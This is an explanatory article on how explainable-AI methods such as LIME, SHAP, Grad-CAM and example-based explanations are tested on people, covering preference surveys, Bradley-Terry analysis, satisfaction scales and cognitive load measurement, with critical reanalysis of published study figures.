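# Testing AI explanations on people: preference surveys and cognitive load measurement

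## What is tested when explanations are tested on people

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system gave a certain output. People want these methods because a neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on learned numbers, and nobody can read reasons directly from those numbers. An explanation method produces an account of the output for a person, usually after the fact. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Under that definition, a person has to look at an explanation to determine whether it is good.

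Researchers who test explanations on people can ask participants which explanation they like or how well they think they understand the system. They can also give them a test, record their decisions, or measure how hard they had to think. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so "tested on people" means little unless the reader knows which measures a study used.

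### One decision explained four ways

Suppose an AI system sorts tweets by sentiment and labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. (The sentence comes from *Anchors* (2018), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin.) Someone who wants to know why could get four rather different answers:

- A feature attribution marks the words that influenced the output and how much, for example with "not" in strong green and "bad" in a faint tint.
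- An example-based explanation shows similar tweets from the data on which developers trained the system, such as "not a bad way to spend an evening", along with their labels.
- An if-then rule gives a condition: if the tweet contains both "not" and "bad", the system answers "positive".
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the output: had the tweet read "not good", the system would have answered "negative".

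The user studies reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) often test LIME and SHAP, two of the methods for producing such answers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the tweet with random words missing and runs the system on each copy. LIME then fits a simple formula with one weight per word to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and shows the few words that matter most. For a picture, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

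*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the system's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose the expected "positive" score for the phrase "not bad" is 0.5 before either word is known, 0.4 given only "not", 0.1 given only "bad", and 0.9 given both. If "not" comes first, it contributes −0.1 and "bad" then contributes +0.5. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −0.4 and "not" then contributes +0.8. The averages are 0.35 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", which add up to the 0.4 difference between the starting and final scores. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from these averages that "bad" hardly matters, even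 though swapping it for "good" would reverse the answer.

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM explain image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by computing the gradient for each pixel, which is how steeply the score for a class (say, "dog") would change with a small change to that pixel. They drew the pixels with the largest gradients brightest. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*, instead takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to features such as parts of objects but still preserves their locations. It weights that layer's activity by the gradients and adds up the result to get a coarse heat map of the regions that favour "dog".

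The Anchor method produces the if-then rule. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that keeps the output most stable when the rest of the input varies at random. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, it stopped once the output stayed the same at least 95% of the time. Counterfactual methods often start from Wachter and colleagues' 2017 formulation. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) describes it as a search for an input that gets the desired output while staying as close as possible to the original.

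Any of these explanations can be wrong about the system. LIME's formula is a straight-line approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of that form if the system is highly non-linear even close to the input. Study participants normally have no way to notice such errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats correctness as a property of the explanation and understanding as a state of the user. A study that only asks people for their reactions provides evidence about the users, who can find an explanation clear and convincing even when it misdescribes the system.

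### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is, and researchers still use their division.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in its real setting, for instance by measuring whether it helps doctors make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing this with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but gives them a simpler task that lay participants can do and that ideally keeps the essence of the original. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree. This makes sense mainly when earlier human studies have shown that the proxy tracks something people need.

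Most of the studies in the following sections are human-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three forms for such experiments, and the tweet shows how much the participant's task differs between them.

In a binary forced choice, the participant sees two explanations of the same output, such as coloured words and similar tweets, and picks the one they think is better. They can answer without understanding anything about the system. Jeyakumar and others surveyed people using such choices for several kinds of data.

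In forward simulation, the participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) treats correct predictions as a sign that the person understands why the system produces its outputs. A participant who learns from the word weights for "This movie is not bad" that "not" counts as positive may well guess wrong about "This movie is not good". Ribeiro and colleagues used this example to argue that word weights leave people unsure where an explanation applies, whereas a rule about "not" and "bad" clearly does not cover the second sentence.

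In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the input, the output and the explanation, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. For the tweet, "replace 'bad' with 'good'" would be a correct answer.

In forward simulation, researchers score a participant's prediction against what the system does, whether or not the system is right. But a decent sentiment classifier mostly agrees with ordinary readers, so a participant can ignore the explanation, judge a tweet for herself and still score well. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanation, or a task on which common sense is useless. Baer and colleagues took the second approach and had participants predict how a simulated classifier would label artificial time series, so that neither background knowledge nor visual intuition could help.

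Lay people are cheaper to recruit than specialists and far more numerous, so researchers can find enough participants to detect modest differences. Simplified tasks also let researchers hold overall complexity fixed or impose a time limit, which they could not do on a hospital ward. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level of testing the most appropriate for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people follow best when they are in a hurry.

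Lay participants doing a simplified task lack the knowledge and circumstances of the eventual user. A clinician, for example, already groups autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders and can take in both as one item. Experts may also prefer a longer, more sophisticated explanation that confirms what they know, while a novice would want a short one. Someone making a decision at a bedside has little time, while a scientist may spend days with the same kind of output. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem the question of which features of the real task a simplified one must keep, and they ask researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. By that rule, an online study of coloured words supports a claim about how people in general read coloured words, but not a claim about radiologists. The gap is small in studies of tweets, because the participants are much like the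 people who would use the system.

### The outcomes that studies record

Six outcomes matter for the rest of the subject. The questions below are what a study of the tweet classifier might use for each.

| Outcome | Question or task for the participant |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations is better? |
| Satisfaction | How satisfied are you with this explanation, from 1 to 7? |
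| Perceived understanding | How well do you understand how the system sorts tweets? |
| Demonstrated understanding | Which label will the system give to this new tweet? |
| Quality of decisions | Here are a tweet, the system's label and an explanation. Is the tweet positive? |
| Cognitive load | How much mental effort did the explanation take? |

Tests of demonstrated understanding and tests of decisions look alike but are scored differently. Researchers check a participant's prediction against the system's output and the participant's decision against the truth. Suppose the system mislabels a sarcastic tweet as positive. A participant who predicts this error gets full marks for understanding, but must then reject the system's label to make the right decision. Researchers call accepting the wrong label overreliance.

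Rong and colleagues collected 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences over five years and found that researchers had covered these outcomes unevenly. Thirty-one papers measured trust in the system, ten measured satisfaction and five measured workload. Perceived understanding, which they call subjective understanding, was measured in 22 papers and demonstrated understanding in 25. Only nine papers measured both, which lets a reader compare people's confidence with their performance. Their scheme has no separate category for preference.

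### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. The theory behind it comes from research on teaching. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) observe that working memory can process only a few new elements at a time and cannot hold them for long. These limits effectively disappear for material that a person has already organised in long-term memory. Learning suffers when the load is too high.

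Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the information itself, meaning the number of elements a person has to consider together. It depends on the reader as well as the material. Sweller and colleagues point out that a fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while someone learning to read has to assemble it from many squiggles. Much the same should hold for explanations, since "debt-to-income ratio" is one element to a loan officer and several to most people on an online panel. Load measured on non-experts may therefore be a poor guide to the load on professionals, even when both see the same screen.

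Extraneous load comes from how the information is presented and what the procedure makes the person do with it. A chart of word weights in a separate window would add extraneous load because the reader would have to find each word in the tweet.

Germane load is the working memory that a person devotes to the material itself. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues counted it as a third kind of load, which added to the total and replaced any extraneous load that a better design removed. Total load should then have stayed the same after such improvements, but numerous experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now treat germane load as the way working memory is divided between the intrinsic and extraneous parts of the task.

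A single effort score is hard to interpret. High effort may mean that the layout was bad, or that the participant was working out something worth knowing, such as how "not" and "bad" combine. Low effort may mean that the explanation was clear or that it was empty. Low load is therefore evidence for an explanation only if people also learned as much from it as from the alternatives. Researchers often measure load with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done, but a total rating does not separate these sources of effort.

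### How rarely anyone runs such tests

Most papers on explainable AI report no test on people, though estimates of the proportion vary. The most extreme estimate is from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and 16 of those were off topic. Among the remaining 237 papers, 128 included some form of human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the original total. Of the other 109, some relied on the claim that their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with human-labelled data.

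The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search required a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study", a standard name for this kind of work, and it missed papers that mention their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

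Smaller reviews have mostly found higher rates of user testing. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and others of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In a review of explainable reinforcement learning, 8 of 25 papers had user testing. Hashemi and colleagues cite a count by Keane and others, which found user testing in under 21% of papers on counterfactual explanations, and another review that put the share for explainable AI under 5%. About one in five seems the better estimate for papers at the main conferences, with 0.7% as a floor for the literature as a whole. In 2026, Baer and colleagues still described user studies as comparatively rare, and partly blamed cost and time.

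Not all of the 128 papers ran good tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even when the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or whether the new method was more explainable than a baseline with grammatical errors.

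## Surveys that ask which explanation is better

The most direct way to compare explanation methods is to have people pick the better of two, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice. Such a survey is easy to run because participants need no training and researchers need no answer key. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) used it to rank six methods by their appeal to lay people, and includes enough figures for readers to check what the ranking is based on.

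### How the survey worked

The team ran four questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Each questionnaire covered one kind of data and one neural network:

- Images: photographs in ten classes, such as ships and aeroplanes (15 questions per person)
- Text: tweets with positive or negative sentiment (12 questions)
- Audio: one-second recordings of ten spoken keywords (6 questions)
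- ECG: traces of the heart's electrical activity, sorted into five types of heartbeat (12 questions)

Five of the six methods mark or mask parts of the input: LIME, SHAP, Anchor, saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that draws more compact heat maps. The sixth, ExMatchina, shows examples from the training data. The team wrote it because they knew of no openly available software for explaining by example. It compares the activity in the network's last convolutional layer for the new input with the activity for the training items, and shows the closest matches.

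The team left out LIME and Anchor for audio and ECG, and saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ for tweets, because adapting them clumsily to those kinds of data could have made them look bad. For audio, the team made videos in which a bar moved along the waveform as the recording played.

Each question showed a random test input, the network's answer and two randomly chosen explanations, and the participant picked the better explanation. A check question asked whether the participant agreed with the network's answer. Few lay people can read an ECG, so the check question in the ECG questionnaire gave the true label and asked only whether the network had got it right. The team discarded people who finished too fast to have read the survey and people who failed 20% of the checks, which left 455 participants and 4,970 answers.

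The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two on offer, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | ExMatchina (examples) | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM++ | Saliency maps | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 89.6% ± 2.6 | 47.7% ± 4.5 | 33.7% ± 4.3 | 50.8% ± 4.5 | 39.4% ± 4.3 | 38.9% ± 4.3 |
| Text | 43.7% ± 3.9 | 70.4% ± 3.6 | 59.9% ± 3.8 | – | – | 25.8% ± 3.5 |
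| Audio | 70.9% ± 4.7 | – | 34.7% ± 4.8 | 48.1% ± 5.3 | 46.1% ± 5.1 | – |
| ECG | 84.8% ± 2.5 | – | 32.8% ± 3.3 | 42.0% ± 3.5 | 40.4% ± 3.5 | – |

Participants preferred examples for everything except tweets, where they preferred LIME's coloured words. Jeyakumar and colleagues think this is because the nearest training pictures usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position and size, while the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the one being explained.

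### Why the rates average 50%

Every question has one winner and one loser, so if each pair of methods comes up equally often, the win rates must average 50%, whatever people think of the explanations. The six rates in the image row add up to 300.1, which gives a mean of 50.0%, and the other three rows also average 50% to within rounding. The 50.8% for Grad-CAM++ on images therefore means that it won about as often as the average method, and doesn't show that people were undecided about it.

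Each method's win rate therefore depends on which methods it was compared with. ExMatchina won so often on images that it lowered every other method's rate. The other five each met it in a fifth of their questions and won an average of 10.4% of those. If they all lost to it equally often, Grad-CAM++ must have won (50.8 − 0.2 × 10.4) / 0.8 = 61% of its remaining questions, and LIME 57%. If the team had not written ExMatchina, they would probably have reported that people prefer Grad-CAM++ for images.

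For the same reason, SHAP's rise from 33.7% on images to 59.9% on tweets is weak evidence that SHAP suits text better than images. On tweets, SHAP was not compared with heat maps, and the examples were poor.

### From averages to single pairings

Researchers often summarise forced choices with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each method i a strength βᵢ, and sets the probability that people prefer i to j at

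P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

The difference between two methods' strengths is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Only these differences matter, so researchers can set one method's strength to zero.

In *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), participants compared explanations written by humans, by GPT-4 and by a method called ECII. They chose the human explanation over ECII's 3,282 times to 693, and over GPT-4's 2,762 times to 1,213. If ECII's strength is set to zero, the human explanations have a strength of ln(3282/693) = 1.56. GPT-4's strength is ln(2762/1213) = 0.82 lower, at about 0.73. The model then predicts that people would choose GPT-4's explanation over ECII's about two thirds of the time, without using any direct comparisons between the two.

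That prediction is reliable only if preferences lie along one scale. To test this assumption, a researcher has to compare the model's predictions with the result of each pairing, but Jeyakumar and colleagues report only the averages. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted strengths depend only on each method's total number of wins, so readers can fit the model to the published averages but can't use them to check whether it fits.

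The tweet questionnaire shows how much this leaves undetermined. Its rates, rounded to whole numbers, are 70% for LIME, 60% for SHAP, 44% for examples and 26% for Anchor. Both columns below produce those four averages. The first comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the averages, and the second is an invented alternative.

| Pairing (share choosing the first) | Bradley-Terry fit | Alternative |
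|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP | 58% | 45% |
| LIME or examples | 70% | 80% |
| LIME or Anchor | 81% | 85% |
| SHAP or examples | 63% | 55% |
| SHAP or Anchor | 76% | 70% |
| Examples or Anchor | 65% | 67% |

In the alternative scenario, most people who see LIME and SHAP side by side prefer SHAP, but LIME still ranks first overall because it beats the two weaker methods by larger margins than SHAP does. A developer choosing between LIME and SHAP for a product needs the direct comparison in the first row, which the published averages don't show.

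Preferences can also run in a circle. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, then each method wins 50% of its questions. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same strength, and a reader would conclude that people have no preference, when they have a definite one in every pairing. This could happen if people judge different pairs by different criteria, say by neatness when they compare two heat maps and by familiarity when one option is a set of photographs.

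Some people see no difference between two explanations, which further complicates these surveys. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) collected 1,080 choices between explanations, 18 from each participant, and many were ties. It used a Bradley-Terry model extended with a parameter for ties. Without some way to account for ties, a survey cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between two strong opinions.

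### Several answers from one person

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes the outcomes of comparisons are independent. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume the same. This is unlikely to be true in a survey like Jeyakumar's, because someone who dislikes heat maps will vote against them repeatedly. Fifteen answers from one person therefore provide less information than one answer each from fifteen people.

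Jeyakumar and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times, and they evidently redrew single answers rather than whole people. The evidence is the width of the published intervals. For n independent answers and a rate p, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side, so we can solve for the n that each interval implies. For Grad-CAM++ on images, that is 3.84 × 0.508 × 0.492 / 0.045², or about 474. Repeating this for every entry in the table, adding up the results and halving the total (because each answer counts for two methods) gives about 4,970 answers, which matches the number the survey collected.

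In the worst case, each participant gives the same verdict on a method every time it comes up. A given method came up in about five of a participant's 15 image questions, so the survey would contain only a fifth as much independent evidence about it, and the intervals would widen by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. They would then be 89.6% ± 5.8 for examples and 50.8% ± 10 for Grad-CAM++, which are still far apart. The tweet result is less certain, because its intervals could widen about 2.4 times, to 70.4% ± 8.8 for LIME and 59.9% ± 9.3 for SHAP, and these overlap. The correct widths are presumably somewhere between the published ones and these.

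Answers about the same input may resemble each other too. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, addressed both problems in a study of 796 Mechanical Turk participants who each made ten pairwise choices. Their statistical model estimates the effect of the explanation method while accounting for each person's ability and each item's easiness. The items varied much more than the people, so a survey with hundreds of participants can still provide weak evidence if it uses few test inputs. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collects judgements from mental health clinicians, similarly adds parameters for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model.

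### What nobody asked the participants

Jeyakumar's ranking shows which explanations appealed to participants, and better statistics would only make it more precise. The participants never had to predict what the network would do with a new input or use an explanation to decide anything. The check questions tested whether they had looked at the input, so a person could pass all of them without reading any explanations.

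Jeyakumar and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their results identify the methods that appeal most to people who may know nothing about machine learning, and do not show that any method is inherently superior.

The conference published the NeurIPS reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), and the four reviewers pressed harder. One asked whether the study defines "better" anywhere, and would have given participants a learning period to get used to the explanations. Another doubted that lay people should judge explanations of ECGs at all. A third noted that most people find a waveform much harder to read than a photograph, so it is no surprise that they pick whole examples over coloured stretches of a line. That objection has most force for the ECG result, where 84.8% may say more about how hard ECGs are to read than about the merits of examples.​

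The reviewers also questioned how the team drew the explanations. One wondered whether SHAP would have scored higher at a finer resolution, or whether feature attributions in general would have done better with fewer colours. Participants saw each method in only one visual style, so votes against SHAP could reflect its colours rather than the method itself. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), one reviewer thought the study did not address the fact that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem. The other three found it interesting enough as a first step, and the conference accepted it.

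### Why a correct explanation can lose

One reviewer wrote that the survey actually measures "which explanation approach provides explanations humans agree with the most, on average". Jeyakumar and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of an aeroplane in the sky. A heat map might highlight the sky because the network relied on it, while a person might want the aeroplane to be the reason. In the audio questionnaire, the methods sometimes highlighted stretches with no speech, and in the ECG questionnaire they sometimes highlighted flat sections instead of the spikes. The team calls it ironic that methods lose favour by showing what is important to the network's output.

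If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a heat map that highlights the sky is correct and one that highlights the aeroplane is wrong. A survey participant who has to choose between them knows nothing about the network, so she can only compare each map with how she would recognise an aeroplane herself, and she picks the map of the aeroplane. The map she rejects is also the more useful one, because a network that relies on the sky may well fail on an aeroplane in a hangar.

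Examples avoid this penalty because they do not show which parts of the input mattered. ExMatchina might return three more aeroplanes against a blue sky, which would look convincing whether the network had relied on the wings or the background. The reviewer who raised the point about agreement thought this gave examples an unfair advantage.

When a network relies on the same features as people do, the correct explanation is also the intuitive one, so preferring intuitive explanations does no harm. The bias is worst for systems that rely on features people wouldn't expect, which is also when a correct explanation is most informative. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a real case in the Grad-CAM paper. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it was less accurate on new pictures than on pictures from the search engine that had supplied its training data. Heat maps showed that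 the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced set of pictures rose from 82% to 90%. A survey participant who wanted to see a stethoscope highlighted might have voted against the original heat maps, even though they revealed the problem.

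Jeyakumar's team did not measure correctness, so we can't tell how often this happened in their survey. Some explanations may have been unpopular for good reason. For example, LIME and Anchor gave different explanations when the team ran them again on the same input. For one sample tweet, Anchor's whole explanation was the word "with". That explanation may be accurate even though it looks absurd, because a sentiment classifier could have learned that people who write about doing things with someone tend to be happy.

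### Choices with a right answer

Researchers can ask people for a quick choice and still score it against a standard, as Selvaraju and colleagues did in two Mechanical Turk studies in 2016. They compared Guided Backpropagation, which shows fine pixel-level detail but produces nearly the same picture for every class, with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that detail by the Grad-CAM heat map.

In their first study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object it depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with an older technique called Deconvolution, and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. If they had only the two objects to choose from, guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so even the best result is modest. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that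 Deconvolution gave people more information than Guided Backpropagation, although Guided Backpropagation is nicer to look at. A preference survey could easily have ranked Guided Backpropagation above Deconvolution.

The second study asked 54 workers to compare two networks, one more accurate than the other (79.09 against 69.20 on a standard score). The team used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so workers had only the explanations to judge by. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that the more accurate network was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Workers probably favoured the network whose maps looked more sensible. This gave the right answer here, but it would fail for an accurate network that relied on odd features.

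Dinu and colleagues tried a similar task with tables of data. They trained models to predict the prices of Airbnb listings in New York or Los Angeles, then tested them all on New York listings, where the Los Angeles models predictably did worse. Participants saw bar charts of the features that mattered most to each of two models and had to say which model would be more accurate. The researchers also added a control group, whose bar charts showed random numbers.

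| Explanation | Correct, basic data | Correct, data with extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People chose the right model 69.5% of the time with SHAP and 60.2% of the time with random bars on the same data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants without useful information picked the model with the smaller error displayed on the screen, which was the right choice in six of the ten questions. Measured against random bars instead of a 50% chance rate, SHAP's advantage is about 9 percentage points rather than 19, and on the basic data it is 3. Jeyakumar's survey had no such control, and because its questions had no right answer, it is hard to see what a control would have measured other than how much people like random bars.

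### Banana graders and software experts

Small preference surveys are common in papers that introduce a new system, and their results are fragile. In *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people involved in grading bananas which of three explanations was most informative. One was a plot that placed the bananas' average colour among the colours for each ripeness grade. It described a simple decision tree and was correct by design. The other two were LIME and SHAP maps of a neural network, and the regions they highlighted looked random.

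Seven people chose the colour plot, three found no explanation useful, and the other ten split almost equally between LIME and SHAP. These numbers hardly support Rizzo and colleagues' conclusion that non-experts prefer simpler explanations, whether or not these are well founded. The colour plot, which was the well-founded explanation, was the most popular single option, and seven votes out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The survey does suggest that half of a group who know bananas well will accept a map that looks random.

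In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) surveyed ten software engineering researchers about LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier that flags reports of design problems in software. Five preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally effective. The order would have reversed if one person had switched from LIME to SHAP, though Sutoyo and colleagues describe a "clear expert preference for LIME".

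The experts' ratings are more informative than their vote, because a single vote for LIME or SHAP doesn't show that each method has different strengths. On a five-point scale, the experts gave LIME 4.0 for accessibility and SHAP 2.4, but rated SHAP slightly higher for informativeness (3.5 against 3.3). One expert found SHAP's plot much more confusing for people without machine learning expertise, but thought its highlighted text gave better insight into the classifier.

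LIME's average selection rate was 14 points higher than SHAP's among lay people looking at photographs. The two methods tied among banana graders, and LIME led by one vote among software researchers. The surveys also differed in their data, the methods compared and the questions asked, so we can't attribute the different results to the audience alone. Still, they are a reason not to assume that one group's ranking holds for another.

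### What preferences are good for

Preference surveys work best when the explanations being compared are equally correct. For example, if a designer draws the same SHAP values as a bar chart and as coloured text, people cannot favour the wrong version. The reviewer who asked about SHAP's resolution and colours suggested making this a separate research question, and a forced choice would suit it well.

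Preference surveys can also give some indication of whether people will use a system. In Rizzo's survey, 80% of participants said their chosen explanation would improve their trust in the model, and 70% said they would give up about 5% of its accuracy for a more transparent decision process. These answers are about imagined use, and people's preferences can change when they have a real decision to make. Participants may also overlook harms to others. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that explanations that use examples expose training data, which for ECGs could mean showing one patient's record to another.

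For some questions, researchers want to know the preference itself. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants choose which of two sets of changes they would rather make to get a different outcome, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates a strength for each feature from their choices. The cost of changing a feature is minus its strength, so the changes that people most readily accept have the lowest cost. Only the participants can say whether they would rather save more money or work longer hours, and their answers could also help train software that predicts such preferences.

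## Satisfaction ratings and explanations that say nothing

A forced choice shows which of two explanations people prefer, but not whether they like either. With a rating scale, participants judge one explanation at a time, usually by marking on a five- or seven-point Likert scale how far they agree with a statement such as "this explanation is satisfying". Unlike win rates in a forced choice, ratings don't have to average 50%, so every method in a study can do well or badly, and an indifferent participant can tick the middle. With ratings, researchers can also show each participant a single version and give one group no explanation.

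The drawback is that participants have to supply their own standard. Someone who sees only SHAP charts has nothing to compare them with, and two people who are equally satisfied may choose different answers, one "agree" and the other "strongly agree".

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, which makes it a form of perceived understanding. On their scale, participants rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the explanation:

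- lets them understand how the tool works
- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the tool
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the tool is
- lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to

The team presented its measures again in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), and researchers still use the scale. The questionnaire in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has almost the same eight statements.

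Hoffman's team started with nine statements based on the psychological literature. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Only three of them called themselves psychologists. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. It was the only statement where agreement lowered the score, so a person who agrees with every remaining statement now gives the top score.

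Researchers usually summarise such judgements with a formula that Lawshe published in 1975, the content validity ratio:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of judges and nₑ is the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if half do. Hoffman and colleagues also counted the "useful" votes, which makes the test much easier to pass. If 15 of 35 judges called a statement essential and 12 called it useful, Lawshe's ratio would be −0.14, and theirs would be 0.54. Even on the easier count, the averages for different groups of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, around the 0.50 that they cite as the minimum.

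The team then had eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large gap, but with so few raters it wasn't statistically significant (p < .08). The printed F = .455 doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average for good explanations is also above 40, the maximum for eight five-point items, so the raters apparently used a different version of the scale. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this evidence seems too weak to support that.

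### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, wanted a quick measure of how useful an explanation is and how usable its interface is. They define causability as how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular context. Their scale has ten statements and is modelled on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire for rating computer interfaces. One statement is "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Others cover whether the user needed support, found inconsistencies or could change the level of detail. The scale suits professionals better than an online panel, since one statement refers to "the context of my work" and another to medical guidelines.

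The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. It runs from 0.2 to 1, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6. The usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, but agreeing with any causability statement raises the explanation's score. Holzinger and colleagues also warn that the steps between answers may not be equal, which makes averages hard to interpret.

Their only trial was an illustration in which one doctor gave a heart disease risk calculator a score of 0.86. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, had 15 experts judge an Italian translation, using the strict form of Lawshe's formula. They dropped the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, which scored 0.08 against a minimum of 0.49. The statement about causality, which is closest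 to the scale's purpose, scored only 0.55. Five students then thought aloud while filling in the new version. Attanasio and Mortezapour leave later studies to test whether people give the same answers a second time.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave the scale to 104 people who had played blackjack with a neural network's advice. Some groups also saw the concepts the network had detected, such as the total value of their cards. Players who had an accurate network and saw these concepts gave the highest score, 0.78. But players who had the same network and saw no explanations gave 0.74, as high as the scores from some groups that did see them. The players without explanations were presumably rating the advice or the game. Furby and colleagues suggest the scores were so close because each person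 rated one version instead of ranking several.

### What agreement among items shows

Researchers who use these scales often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different items go together. If all k items vary equally and their average correlation is r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 without saying whose answers they used to calculate it. For eight items, that alpha corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43, but they report 0.71, which would give an alpha of about 0.95. One of the two reported figures is probably wrong. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.746 for the same scale.

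A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not that they measure understanding. In one of Hoffman's bad explanations, computers forecast a hurricane by looking up past hurricanes that started in the same place and picking the path most of them took. This is wrong, but it is easy to follow and seems complete. Suppose half the raters believe it and answer 5 to every item, while the other half are suspicious and answer 2 to every item. The items then correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, although nobody has learned how forecasts work.

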